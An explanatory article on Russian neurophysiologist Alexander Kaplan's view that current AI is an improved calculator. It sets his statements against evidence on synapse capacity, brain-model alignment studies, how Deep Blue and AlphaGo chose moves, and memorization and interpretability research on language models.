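# Alexander Kaplan's argument that artificial intelligence is not intelligence in the brain's sense

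## Alexander Kaplan and what he has said about artificial intelligence

Alexander Yakovlevich Kaplan is a Russian neurophysiologist who heads the Laboratory of Neurophysiology and Neurocomputer Interfaces at Lomonosov Moscow State University. He builds brain–computer interfaces, devices that record brain activity and turn it into commands for a machine. He has told Russian audiences that existing artificial intelligence (AI) is an improved calculator, and that nobody understands the brain well enough to build a machine that works like one.

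Kaplan's remarks on AI are brief and scattered. Most date from 2017 to 2021, and several are available here as a reporter's paraphrase or a translation. They are easier to understand alongside his laboratory work.

### Career and laboratory

Kaplan started a research group on the human brain at Moscow State University in 1986, according to *Кафедра физиологии человека и животных биологического факультета МГУ имени М.В. Ломоносова* (Аббасова, Абрамочкин and colleagues, 2024), a centenary history of his department that he wrote with 25 others. The group studied people doing operators' work and looked for early bodily signs of mental exhaustion. It mainly used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's summed electrical activity from the scalp. In his 1999 doctoral thesis on "non-stationary EEG", Kaplan treated the recording as a series of short, statistically steady stretches,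 each reflecting a separate operation in particular regions of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He and three co-authors had already published a mathematical method for dividing the signal into such stretches, listed under 1998 in Math-Net.Ru's bibliography *Kaplan, Aleksandr Yakovlevich*.

In the early 2000s the group moved from analyzing brain activity to using it. Kaplan explained in Programmer Magazine's *The power of thought* (2011) that he wanted to know whether people can control features of their own EEG, so his team connected those features directly to the color settings of a computer monitor without telling the subjects. By Kaplan's account, the subjects' brain activity still steered the screen toward a preferred color without their knowing it. According to the department, the resulting 2005 paper was the first in Russia to describe a working brain–computer interface of the authors'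 own design.

The laboratory dates from 2007. One of its products, NeuroChat, lets people who have lost their speech after a stroke spell text letter by letter. Аббасова and colleagues report that 500 hospital complexes in Russia use it. In 2020, the university gave Kaplan its highest award, the Lomonosov Prize, for ten years of work on interfaces.

### Nerve cells and artificial neural networks

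In *Not a head, but a computer*, written for the Russian popular-science site N+1 with Kaplan as her adviser, Ermolova (2019) described how nerve cells signal. A nerve cell at rest holds a voltage of about −70 millivolts relative to its surroundings, and signals from other cells raise or lower it. If the voltage climbs to roughly −55 millivolts, the cell fires, sending a brief electrical pulse down its outgoing fiber to a synapse, the junction with another cell. There the pulse triggers the release of a chemical that carries the signal across the gap and makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. Ermolova added that an electrode on the scalp registers only the total activity of many neighboring cells, after skull and skin have distorted it.

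This blurred signal is still enough for typing. The user watches letters light up on a screen, and about 300 milliseconds after the wanted letter lights up, the EEG shows a small upward jump in voltage, which researchers call the P300. Random activity hides a single jump, so the software lights up each letter several times and averages the results. Other interfaces detect imagined movement. When a person imagines moving a hand, rhythms of about 10 to 20 cycles per second weaken over the motor cortex on the opposite side of the head. Imagined actions yield four to six usable commands, as Kaplan wrote in *When we become cyborgs* (2019), and the typing speed by EEG is about ten characters a minute, compared with more than ninety for two fingers on a keyboard.

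To recognize imagined actions, researchers first record stretches of EEG while a person pictures something agreed on beforehand. An algorithm finds features that tell these stretches apart, then checks new activity for anything similar.

Training an artificial neural network follows the same plan, usually on a much larger scale. Such a network is a program made of many simple units joined by adjustable numbers, which engineers call weights or parameters. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights on its incoming connections, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function:

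y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is an adjustable offset, and f is a simple function, such as one that turns every negative total into zero. A weight sets how strongly one unit affects another, which is why people compare it to a synapse.

The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. The training program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and adjusts the weight slightly to reduce it. After many repetitions, the network can often handle examples that were not in its training data. A large language model, the type of network behind ChatGPT, is trained this way on text, and the right answer is whatever comes next in the text. Developers then usually train it further to answer questions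 and carry out tasks.

Researchers who decode brain signals soon run into the limits of training a network on labeled examples. Kaplan told Ermolova that engineers teach a network to read license plates by showing it plates many times and giving it the correct numbers each time. They cannot do this with signals from nerve cells, because in most cases nobody knows what the signals mean. At the time of the article, researchers could recognize no more than about a dozen intentions or mental images from EEG. Even the best laboratories detected an intention to clench the right fist in at most 80 to 85 percent of attempts, and telling an imagined banana from an imagined orange was only slightly more accurate than guessing. Ermolova added that neither the accuracy nor the list of recognizable intentions and images had improved in more than 15 years, despite large advances in computing.

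This experience could make a scientist wary of comparing brains to computers, although Kaplan does not make that connection in any of his known statements. Not everyone in his field shares this wariness. HSE University's *Alexey Ossadtchi gave a lecture at a seminar* summarizes a talk by the director of another Moscow center for brain interfaces. According to the summary, modern networks take account of context by changing their weights according to the input, recurrent links can make their output depend on an internal state, and the brain uses similar principles.

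### Statements from 2011 to 2019

Kaplan's early public statements do not address AI. In the 2011 interview he talked about toy cars and puzzles that people control through EEG, and about his plans for a prosthetic hand. On 25 January 2012 he addressed a seminar on the philosophical problems of artificial intelligence at the Institute of Philosophy in Moscow, with the philosopher David Dubrovsky as his respondent, but his subject was "brain reading" and he gave no verdict on whether machines are intelligent. In his abstract, *Технологии визуализации активности мозга (ЭЭГ, ЭМГ, МРТ и др.)* (2012), he considered whether a person can change the EEG by thought alone so that each mental act always matches one pattern. He doubted that instruments could read thoughts even in principle. He gave the example of a book, whose contents involve hundreds of millions or billions of brain cells, so that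 recovering the book from the brain is practically impossible. He also planned to discuss whether an "alphabet" of EEG patterns exists in advance or whether technology could help to form one, and he returned to something like the second possibility nine years later.

Kaplan's best-known remark on AI comes from a lecture reported in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, by ITMO News, the news service of a university in St. Petersburg. He was discussing the growing load of information on the human brain. He agreed that handing some tasks to a robot would relieve it, but said one first has to find out whether artificial intelligence exists. In his opinion, there was "nothing in the world that would at least resemble an AI", and existing programs were "a slight, sometimes quite decent, improvement on a calculator". Both phrases appear as direct quotations, though the English wording may be a translator's.

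Kaplan gave his reasons in the same lecture. He said that programs that beat champions at chess and Go do so by consulting records of earlier games, and are therefore assistants rather than rivals. He also argued that the brain has vastly more connections than a processor has working elements, and that each connection can take many more states than the two available to a processor element.

The report also makes a historical argument, which is not in quotation marks and may be the journalist's rather than Kaplan's. It traces today's programs back to earlier mechanical helpers, including Charles Babbage's calculating engine and Semen Korsakov's "homeoscope", a 19th-century device for searching stored information. The report then cites John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", as defining it as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", and concludes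 that he too saw only assistants without intelligence of their own. This misreads McCarthy, who offered those words as a definition of intelligence in general and went on to say that some machines have it to some degree.

One contrast Kaplan drew between people and machines is now out of date. He suggested that people do not need fast internal signaling to follow language because they work from meanings and anticipate the words, which machines cannot do. Developers now train large language models first to predict how a text continues, so anticipation alone no longer separates people from machines. Whether these models work from meaning is a separate question.

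Kaplan did see a use for these assistants. He said an electronic add-on to the brain would turn people into "cybersymbs", his word for a human in symbiosis with a helper that has far more computing power. Two years later, he used the term "artificial intelligence" without objection, telling Ermolova that AI technologies could bring out the brain's unused potential even without implanted electronics. He also hoped for a self-learning channel between brain and computer that would combine machine learning with the brain's ability to rewire its own connections.

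His 2019 essay for the site PostNauka, which survives in an English translation from that December, goes further. Kaplan wrote that if an interface could ever address a processor's memory cells directly, outside processors could become like a "third hemisphere" of the brain, with the person still in control. He allowed that engineers could in theory build an artificial brain from silicon that would reproduce a natural brain's structure to some extent and last almost forever. But he ruled out copying a living person's mind into it, since nobody knows the codes that nerve cells use. So his objection in 2017 was to the machines of the day, not to silicon as a material.

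### The 2021 paper and the idea of a partner

The theme of partnership appeared in headlines before it appeared in the scientific record. Известия's *Сплести нейросети* (2019), an article featuring Kaplan, ran under a title about a link between an "artificial mind" and the human brain. Поиск published *Мозг ищет партнера. Человеку необходим искусственный интеллект* ("The brain is looking for a partner. Humans need artificial intelligence") in 2020. Editors usually write headlines, so neither title counts as a statement by Kaplan, but the paper he gave at a conference in 2021 does.

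In the abstract of *Brain-artificial intelligence interfaces* (2021), Kaplan called the brain the obvious model for artificial "intelligent systems" (the quotation marks are his). But he wrote that the most essential mechanisms of the brain's intellectual activity remain undiscovered and that there is no "general theory of the brain". He blamed this largely on natural intelligence's subjective representation of reality, whose organization and formats are unknown. Engineers who want to build neuromorphic systems, which resemble the brain in structure or function, can therefore copy only as much of the brain as scientists understand.

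Together with the lecture of 2017, this makes four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

- Machines calculate and search stored records. Researchers can test this by looking at how a program reaches its answers, and by giving it problems whose answers nobody has stored.
- The brain's structure is far richer than that of any machine. This is partly a matter of counting, and partly of deciding which differences affect what a system can do.
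- Nobody knows the brain's working principles, so nobody can copy them. The claim depends on the state of neuroscience and could go out of date.
- Natural intelligence includes a subjective picture of reality. Behavior alone may not settle whether a machine has one, and Kaplan himself says that science cannot yet describe the human version.

Without the missing theory, Kaplan proposed that a system could become neuromorphic by training in two-way communication with a human brain instead of relying on resemblance. The person wears EEG electrodes and needs no implant. An AI module analyzes the signal, forms a hypothesis about which mental act a given pattern belongs to, and presents it to the person through the ordinary senses, for instance on a screen. Over many rounds, the hypotheses become more exact until they fully converge with what the person has in mind. By then, both the person's memory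 and the machine's hold a trace of the exchange, and the two sides have reached an acceptable level of "mutual understanding" (the quotation marks are Kaplan's).

The design partly solves the problem he had described to Ermolova. Nobody can label brain signals from outside, but the person producing them knows what he or she was thinking and can respond to a guess. The person may also learn to produce patterns that are easier to tell apart, much as the subjects of the 2005 experiment affected the screen without knowing how. But feedback cannot recover information that never reaches the scalp, and by the 2019 estimates only a small part of mental activity does. The abstract contains no experimental results. "Understanding" in this scheme amounts to successful coordination, which a machine could achieve without any subjective picture of reality.

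Kaplan had earlier said that nothing resembling AI exists, but this is less of a reversal than it seems. He had already described a symbiosis of people and machines in 2017, and in 2021 he still held that the essence of natural intelligence was undiscovered. In his account, the machine's role changed from an assistant that sorts through options to a partner that adapts to one particular person. He may also have simply adopted the name that others used. He has not explained the change in any known statement.

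His laboratory has continued along this path. Аббасова and colleagues mention work on "generation 5.0" interfaces, which contain elements of AI and have the potential to copy "semantic fields" of the human psyche. This aim is surprisingly bold, given that Kaplan doubted anyone could read the mind's contents, but the book has 26 authors and the phrase may not be his. They also write in the same passage that Kaplan's former students are looking for ways to create human-oriented AI. No lecture or interview from 2022 to 2026 in which Kaplan judges ChatGPT or the models that followed it has come to light.

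## How artificial neural networks differ from the brain

Kaplan begins his case that the brain is far richer in structure than any machine by counting its connections. In his 2017 lecture, he used a figure of 86 billion nerve cells, which the Brazilian researcher Suzana Herculano-Houzel had reported in 2009, and said each cell has 10,000 to 15,000 links to others. ITMO News quotes his total as "a million billions of links", compared with about 3 billion working elements in the most advanced processor then in production.

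### Counting synapses and weights

His multiplication is correct. It gives between 860 and 1,290 trillion synapses, or 0.86 to 1.29 million billion. Kaplan added that each synapse can take 26 different strengths, while a processor element has two states. A memory cell with N distinguishable states holds log₂N bits, and log₂26 is about 4.7, the figure he gave. For the whole brain, that would come to:

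860 trillion × 4.7 bits ≈ 4.0 million billion bits ≈ 500 terabytes

1,290 trillion × 4.7 bits ≈ 6.1 million billion bits ≈ 760 terabytes

Kaplan used *War and Peace* as an example of machine memory. The book takes up about 2.5 megabytes at one byte per character, and the brain's total capacity would hold 200 to 300 million copies.

Kaplan did not give this total himself, and he doubted that anyone can measure the brain's memory in terabytes. He said nobody knows whether the synapse is the brain's memory cell, or whether the brain stores letters, words or meanings. Synapses also have no common clock, so some pass their signals on late and others early.

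Theoretical work on memory supports his caution. *Shannon Information Capacity of Discrete Synapses* (2008) models a cell that learns patterns through many synapses at once. The information stored per synapse falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs. For reproducing a learned output pattern, the maximum is 0.69 bits per synapse. The number of strengths a synapse can have therefore sets an upper limit on storage, and the usable amount may be much lower. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* starts from 5 to 10 raw bits per synapse, divides by ten to allow for redundancy, and estimates roughly 100 terabytes for the whole brain.

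The comparison with a processor has a different weakness, which is that a processor element is a general-purpose switch, while the closer counterpart of a synapse is a weight. A computer stores each weight in several two-state cells, and sixteen cells allow up to 65,536 values, far more than the 26 of a synapse.

Developers have since found that networks can work with much less gradation in each weight. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that anyone can download (Kimi, 2026). K3 stores its weights in a four-bit format, which gives each weight at most 16 settings, apart from a scaling factor that a group of weights shares. DeepSeek lists 1.6 trillion weights for its V4 Pro model and also uses four bits for much of it. K3 competes with the strongest commercial models on many tests, so a lack of fine gradation in each connection does not seem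 to be what limits a network.

Estimates of the number of connections in the brain also vary. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* gives 100 trillion, about a tenth of Kaplan's count.

| System | Connections or elements | States of each | Storage if every state counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor in Kaplan's 2017 comparison | 3 billion | 2 | 0.4 gigabytes |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | up to 16 | 1.4 terabytes |
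| Brain, by Quanta Magazine's count | 100 trillion | 26 | 59 terabytes |
| Brain, by Kaplan's count | 860–1,290 trillion | 26 | 500–760 terabytes |

Kaplan's comparison put the brain about 300,000 to 400,000 times ahead. Against K3's weights, the brain's lead in connections falls to between 300 and 460 times by his count, and to about 36 times by the lower count. Treating one weight as equal to one synapse probably understates the brain's lead, because a modern network needs five to eight layers of units to reach the complexity of a single nerve cell, according to Quanta Magazine.

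### Where the 26 levels come from

Kaplan told his audience that the American neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski had "managed to prove" that synapses have 26 levels. Sejnowski and his co-authors inferred the number from the size of synapses in rats. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (2015), Bartol, Bromer and colleagues used electron microscope images to reconstruct a block of the hippocampus, a region that helps form new memories. The block measured 6 by 6 by 5 thousandths of a millimeter and contained 449 synapses. Most were on spines, small knobs on a nerve cell's receiving branches. Earlier research had shown that larger spine heads are associated with stronger synapses.

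The researchers looked for places where one outgoing fiber touched the same receiving branch twice. Both synapses in such a pair have carried the same signals to the same cell, so if experience sets their strength precisely, they should be the same size. The team found ten suitable pairs in the block and seven more in two other rats. The sizes matched closely: in the typical pair, the standard deviation was only 8.3 percent of the mean. Across the whole sample, the largest spine heads had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. The number of levels is the number of distinguishable steps that fit into that range:

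N = log 60 / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × z) ≈ 26

Here z is about 1.02, which corresponds to telling neighboring sizes apart 69 percent of the time. With a stricter threshold of 76 percent, the number falls to 23.

Reading a synapse's strength is slow because the synapse often fails to release its chemical when a pulse arrives, so a single pulse reveals little. Bartol and colleagues calculated that if a synapse releases its chemical one time in ten, it takes about 1,300 pulses to average out the randomness, or nearly 22 minutes at one pulse per second. A computer reads the exact value of a weight in an artificial network every time.

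Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) later revised the group's method in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*. They sorted the spine sizes from the same block into bins and found 24 levels, give or take 5.4, and between 4.1 and 4.59 bits. The revised result therefore still supports Kaplan's number for this patch of tissue.

It does not hold even for the rest of the hippocampus. In the dentate gyrus, a neighboring part, Bromer, Bartol and colleagues (2018) found only 6.5 distinct synapse sizes (*Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate gyrus synapses*). Using the newer method, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2022) found 5 there, or about 2 bits (*Regional and LTP-Dependent Variation of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity in Rat Hippocampus*). At 2 bits per synapse, the estimate for the whole brain would fall to between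 215 and 320 terabytes.

Kaplan also said that the 26 levels explain the brain's flexibility and its changing connections, which are "so unattainable for machines and artificial neural networks". The number of levels cannot explain this difference, since an ordinary 16-bit weight can take thousands of times as many values. The brain's advantage here is in when and how its connections change.

### Timing, chemistry, learning and energy

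In the formula for an artificial unit, each input is a single number. Nerve cells send pulses, and the pattern and frequency of the pulses can carry information. Quanta Magazine describes a neuron in maggots that fires more the further the body stretches. An artificial unit can imitate this neuron because the unit's output can represent a firing rate. But a single number cannot also record when each pulse arrived. This timing affects learning, because a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on whether pulses arrive just before or just after the receiving cell fires.

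The brain also controls its cells with neuromodulators, signaling chemicals that spread widely and change how whole groups of cells respond over seconds to minutes. As Ermolova noted, even an ordinary transmitter such as acetylcholine excites or inhibits the receiving cell depending on the situation, whereas a weight keeps its sign until someone retrains the network. The neurobiologist Mac Shine told Quanta Magazine, "You would have no idea where to put that in a neural network." Srikanth Ramaswamy, who heads a neural circuits laboratory at Newcastle University, is more hopeful. In preliminary work, his team found that networks learned better when their artificial units had different firing rates, which suggests that engineers can reproduce some of the brain's variety without its chemistry.

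The brain and artificial neural networks differ most sharply in how they learn during use. Samavat and colleagues compared control tissue from the dentate gyrus with tissue that had undergone long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of synapses after intense stimulation. The number of distinct synapse sizes doubled from 5 to 10 within 30 minutes, and the increase lasted at least two hours. A large language model normally keeps the same weights from one conversation to the next, and it retains information from a conversation only through text that the software feeds back in.

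A brain changes its connections as it works, while engineers can train a model further at any time but do so as a separate step. The instructions for K3 include an example in which the model lists five random numbers in its hidden reasoning and shows the user only three. If the user then asks for the other two, the program must send the earlier reasoning back with the question, because K3 has not stored the numbers in its weights. Kimi requires developers to return every earlier message in full, including this reasoning.

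The energy use of brains and artificial neural networks is hard to compare. The brain runs on about 20 watts, while Kimi recommends running K3 on at least 64 specialized processors, each of which draws many times that much power, but such a cluster answers many people at once. Leo Kozachkov, a computational neuroscientist, told Quanta Magazine that researchers also disagree about whether the brain's training includes only one lifetime of learning or hundreds of millions of years of evolution as well. The brain clearly uses less power while it is running, but there is no agreed figure for the total energy that either one uses, including training.

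These differences support Kaplan's view that today's networks are not copies of the brain, but they do not establish whether a machine needs any of these features to be intelligent.

### The missing neural code

In 2019, Kaplan gave Ermolova a more fundamental reason why computers and brains are incompatible. When two computers exchange pulses, he said, an engineer can tell from the addresses and the protocol that data is moving from one place in memory to another. The brain has "no data formats, no addresses, no codes". The meaning of a pulse to the receiving cell depends on that cell's interactions with thousands of others, which change every second with a passing thought or a stomach cramp. The same difficulty arises when a machine sends signals to the brain. The machine can stimulate a group of cells at some frequency, but this is not the brain's natural code, so the brain can learn only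 roughly what the machine is sending.

The rat tissue offers some support. Bartol and colleagues also compared 127 pairs of synapses in which one fiber touched two different receiving branches. The two synapses in each pair were no more alike in size than synapses paired at random, so the same pulse can have very different effects on different branches.

An artificial neural network has no fixed code of this kind either. Training sets each weight separately, and the meaning of a unit's output depends on the many units around it. Engineers who train two networks from different random starting weights cannot expect a meaningful result from connecting a unit in one to a unit in the other. Kaplan's argument distinguishes the brain from a conventional processor, with its addresses and protocols, much better than from a trained network. Only the constant change he described still distinguishes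 the brain from a trained network.

Kaplan's EEG evidence is also open to more than one interpretation. Laboratories have trouble recognizing from EEG that a person intends to make a fist or is imagining a fruit, which might mean that the brain has no stable code for these thoughts. It might also mean that the scalp is a poor place to look for one, since the signal there is blurred and misses much of the activity deep in the brain.

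Electrodes inside the skull help to separate these explanations. Ermolova described a paralyzed woman who in 2012 used implanted electrodes to steer a robotic arm well enough to feed herself a bar of chocolate. More recently, in *MonkeySee*, Le, Papale and colleagues reconstructed natural images from electrical recordings in the brains of macaque monkeys. The monkeys were looking at the images, so the result does not directly answer the question about imagined fruit in people, but it shows that brain signals can hold far more recoverable detail than one would expect from EEG.

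Implants therefore weaken Kaplan's practical claim more than his theoretical one. A decoder only needs a stable enough relation between the activity of many cells and something the experimenter can observe, so it can work without a key to each pair of cells. For movements and pictures, the experimenter knows the right answer and can train the decoder on it. For a private memory or an abstract thought, usually only the person knows the right answer, a problem Kaplan tried to solve in 2021 by proposing a two-way interface. His objection about scale also still has force. In 2017 he estimated that a device with a thousand electrodes would pick up about two thousand cells, out of hundreds of millions in just one region.

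### Comparing activity in networks and brains

Researchers can also test the resemblance directly by showing the same pictures to an animal and a network. They record nerve cells in the animal's inferior temporal cortex, a region that helps it recognize objects, and fit a weighted sum of the network's unit outputs to each cell's response. They then use these sums to predict the cells' responses to pictures left out of the fitting. The score is the share of the variation in those responses that the network predicts.

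Networks do surprisingly well on this test, even though nobody trained them on brain data. Muzellec and Kar (2025) report in *Reverse Predictivity* that good models score about 50 percent. This counts against Kaplan's claim that engineers can copy only as much of the brain as scientists understand, because engineers made these networks partly brain-like by training them on images alone, without a theory of the brain.

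Muzellec and Kar, of York University in Toronto, then reversed the test and tried to predict the network's units from the monkey's nerve cells. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), they used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, including bears, faces, chairs and planes, against natural backgrounds, and 300 more showing the same objects as outlines, drawings or other artistic variations. They could not predict many of the network's units from the brain.

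The mismatch seems to come from the networks, not from electrodes sampling too few cells to predict well in this direction. When the researchers predicted one monkey's cells from another's, the two directions gave similar results. Muzellec and Kar divided the networks' units into "common" ones, which the brain's activity predicts, and "unique" ones, which it does not. The common units also predicted behavior better. The findings appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026.

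The mismatch depends partly on how a network is trained. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, changed how an image network learns without giving it any brain data. Their training method pushed the network to concentrate its activity in fewer independent patterns, partly because earlier work had found a characteristic distribution of this kind in the visual cortex. On recordings from 168 sites in macaques, the share of the network's activity that could be predicted from brain activity rose from 12 to 29 percent, but the network became somewhat worse at predicting brain activity. Some of the gain may have occurred only because a system with fewer independent patterns is easier to predict, so it does not show that the new network solves the task as a monkey does.

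How well networks match the brain also depends on what the animal is doing. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compared monkeys passively viewing images with monkeys performing a task. Networks predicted the nerve cells' responses less well during the task, and the drop was much larger for responses 170 to 200 milliseconds after the image appeared than for those at 70 to 100 milliseconds. Later responses have more time to draw on feedback between cells, which these models are known to capture poorly.

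Evidence that artificial networks process language as the brain does is encouraging but easy to overinterpret. Ev Fedorenko's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the two can process sentences in similar ways, Quanta Magazine reports. Networks trained only on text can also predict how the visual cortex responds to photographs, and some researchers took this as a sign that language shapes human vision. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025) tested that idea with the same 1,000 captioned photographs in four people and six macaques. The models showed markedly similar patterns of success in both species. Since macaques have no language, the models' ability to predict visual responses cannot by itself show that language organizes the visual cortex. The predictions may work simply because the captions and photographs represent the same scenes.

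Researchers still dispute how much such predictions reveal about mechanism. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) judges a network by the standard of how one animal's brain activity maps onto another's, and concludes that good prediction and an accurate mechanism need not conflict. But a model can predict brain activity well and still work differently inside. As The Transmitter's *Trading places* argues, researchers who want to explain a mechanism have to measure and alter its parts and see which predictions still hold. This is far easier in an artificial network, where they can inspect and change every weight, than in a living brain.

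## Whether machines only look up stored answers

In his 2017 lecture, Kaplan called AI an improved calculator. He based this largely on the claim that chess and Go programs win by consulting records of earlier games, which he called cheating, in the good sense. "Has anyone ever been allowed to peek at their laptop during a championship?" he asked, according to ITMO News. He also said that a human player does the same thing with a much smaller memory. By that account, the contest is unfair, but the player and the program differ only in the size of their memory.

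ITMO News lists three winning programs: Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, Deep Fritz 10, which beat Vladimir Kramnik in 2007, and AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol in 2015. The last two dates are wrong, though the errors may be the journalist's. Deep Fritz won its match in late 2006. AlphaGo beat Lee in March 2016, as its developers Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) note in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. An earlier version of AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, which may explain the wrong date.

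### Chess programs

IBM's Deep Blue did consult stored games. Its developers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, described three stores in *Deep Blue* (2002). An opening book of about 4,000 positions, prepared with grandmasters' help, gave the machine moves it could play without calculating. A second store summarized 700,000 master games and gave extra credit to moves that strong players had often chosen. A third held the correct result for every position with five or fewer pieces.

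Deep Blue searched for its moves during most of the game, between the opening and such endings. It worked through its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on. At the end of each line, it scored the position with a formula that covered thousands of features, such as king safety. It assumed the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for Deep Blue, and played the move with the best guaranteed score.

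In the 1997 match, Deep Blue examined an average of 126 million positions per second. At about 80 positions a game, 700,000 games contain about 56 million positions, which Deep Blue's search could match in about half a second. Kaplan's account therefore fits the opening and the stage when only a few pieces remain, but leaves out most of what the machine did in between.

Deep Fritz followed the same general plan on an ordinary computer, and its match against Kramnik answers Kaplan's question about the laptop. The rules let Kramnik see the program's opening book on his own screen for as long as the program was playing from it. He saw the candidate moves, statistics from grandmaster games and the program's own preferences. He still lost four points to two, although in one of his two defeats he overlooked a checkmate in one move.

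### How AlphaGo chose a move

A Go board has 361 points, which allows far too many sequences of moves for Deep Blue's method, and nobody had found a good formula for scoring a position. DeepMind's AlphaGo instead used two artificial neural networks. The policy network proposed the next move, and the value network predicted the winner (DeepMind, 2017). DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it by having it play against itself. The developers trained the value network on those games.

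A made-up example shows how the two work together. Suppose only two moves are worth considering, and the policy network gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B a probability of 0.2. The program now runs many simulations. Each one starts from the current position and follows the move with the highest value of

Q + P × √T / (1 + N)

Here P is the probability the policy network gives the move, N is the number of simulations that have tried the move, T is the total number of simulations so far, and Q is the average estimated chance of winning after the move. The formula leaves out a constant that engineers adjust. Q is higher for moves that have turned out well, while the other term is higher for moves that the policy network rates as likely or that the search has rarely tried.

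The simulation continues by the same rule until it reaches a position the program has not yet examined. The value network estimates the chance of winning from there. The program also plays the game to the end with fast, rough moves, combines the two results and uses them to update Q for every move in the simulation that led to that position.

Suppose that after 100 simulations the program has tried A 80 times, with an average of 0.48, and B 20 times, with an average of 0.55:

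A: 0.48 + 0.8 × 10 / 81 ≈ 0.58

B: 0.55 + 0.2 × 10 / 21 ≈ 0.65

The next simulation tries B. If B keeps doing well, the program will eventually have tried it more often than A. When the search ends, the program plays the move it has tried most often, so the search can change a first preference that came from human games.

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played a move that went against the pattern of past games. David Silver, who led the project, told *Wired* in 2016 that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing it, move 37, at one in 10,000. Kaplan's account fits AlphaGo's training, which began with human games, much better than its play. During a match, the program did not need to find a similar game and copy the winner.

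### AlphaGo Zero and learning without human games

DeepMind published a cleaner test in October 2017, after Kaplan's lecture. AlphaGo Zero began with random weights, the rules of Go and no human games at all. It had a single network with two outputs: p, the probabilities of the possible moves, and v, the predicted result. In each position of a self-play game, a search guided by the network produced improved move probabilities, π. The game ended with a result z, which was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusted the weights to reduce

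(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term shrinks as the predicted result approaches the real one, and the second shrinks as the network's move probabilities approach those of the search. The third penalizes large weights, θ, and c sets the strength of the penalty. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better examples to learn from.

Silver and colleagues trained the first version for about three days on 4.9 million games of self-play, with 1,600 simulations per move. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee. After 72 hours it defeated that version 100 games to 0, using four specialized processors to its opponent's 48. A larger network, trained for about 40 days on 29 million games, then beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master had used human data and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

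The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves. This network predicted human moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later tended to play previously unknown variations. It was surprisingly slow to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

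AlphaGo Zero played millions of games against itself, and the training program used them to adjust its weights. The finished player did not consult any archive of games, so Kaplan's idea of peeking at past champions does not fit it.

His other description, of an assistant "instantly sorting through a myriad of options", is more accurate, because AlphaGo Zero did search. But its skill did not come only from search. Without search, its larger network reached a rating of 3,055, compared with 3,144 for the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui using search. With search, AlphaGo Zero's rating rose to 5,185. On this scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75 percent of games.

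### Memorization in language models

A large language model does not normally search a tree of moves, and it has no archive to consult unless developers connect it to a search tool. It can still store text in its weights. For *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-2 generate a large amount of text and checked 1,800 samples they suspected were copied. Of these, 604 contained passages from the training data, including people's names and phone numbers. Some of the passages appeared in only one training document.

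Models can also handle a familiar version of a task and fail on an unfamiliar one. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode a cipher that shifts each letter by a fixed number of places. GPT-4 succeeded 51 percent of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. The decoding procedure is the same in both cases, so a system that only followed it would do equally well on each.

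In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) found another weakness in the models by adding irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems, for example that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Several models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by up to 65 percent, though it fell less than a third as much for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering.

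These tests used models that are now at least two years old, so the size of the failures is a poor guide to how current models would perform. The tests show that a correct answer to a familiar question is weak evidence of a general method, but they cannot show that a model lacks one, since someone who learned arithmetic properly can also fall for a misleading remark.

### Tracing one answer inside a model

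Researchers can look for the method directly by following what happens inside the network. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their company, Anthropic. Because a single unit in such a network usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, they trained a second network to reproduce the first network's internal signals from a large set of "features". Only a few features are active at any time, and many correspond to something a person can recognize, such as a place. The researchers then calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the word the model produced.

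In one example, the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital city and led to the answer, Austin. The researchers also found a weaker direct route from Dallas to Austin, which looks more like a stored association.

To test this explanation, they suppressed the Texas features and put in California features from another prompt. The model then answered Sacramento. If it had only been completing a memorized sentence about Dallas, changing the state at this intermediate step should not have produced the matching capital. The model had stored the facts about Texas and California, but it combined them while answering.

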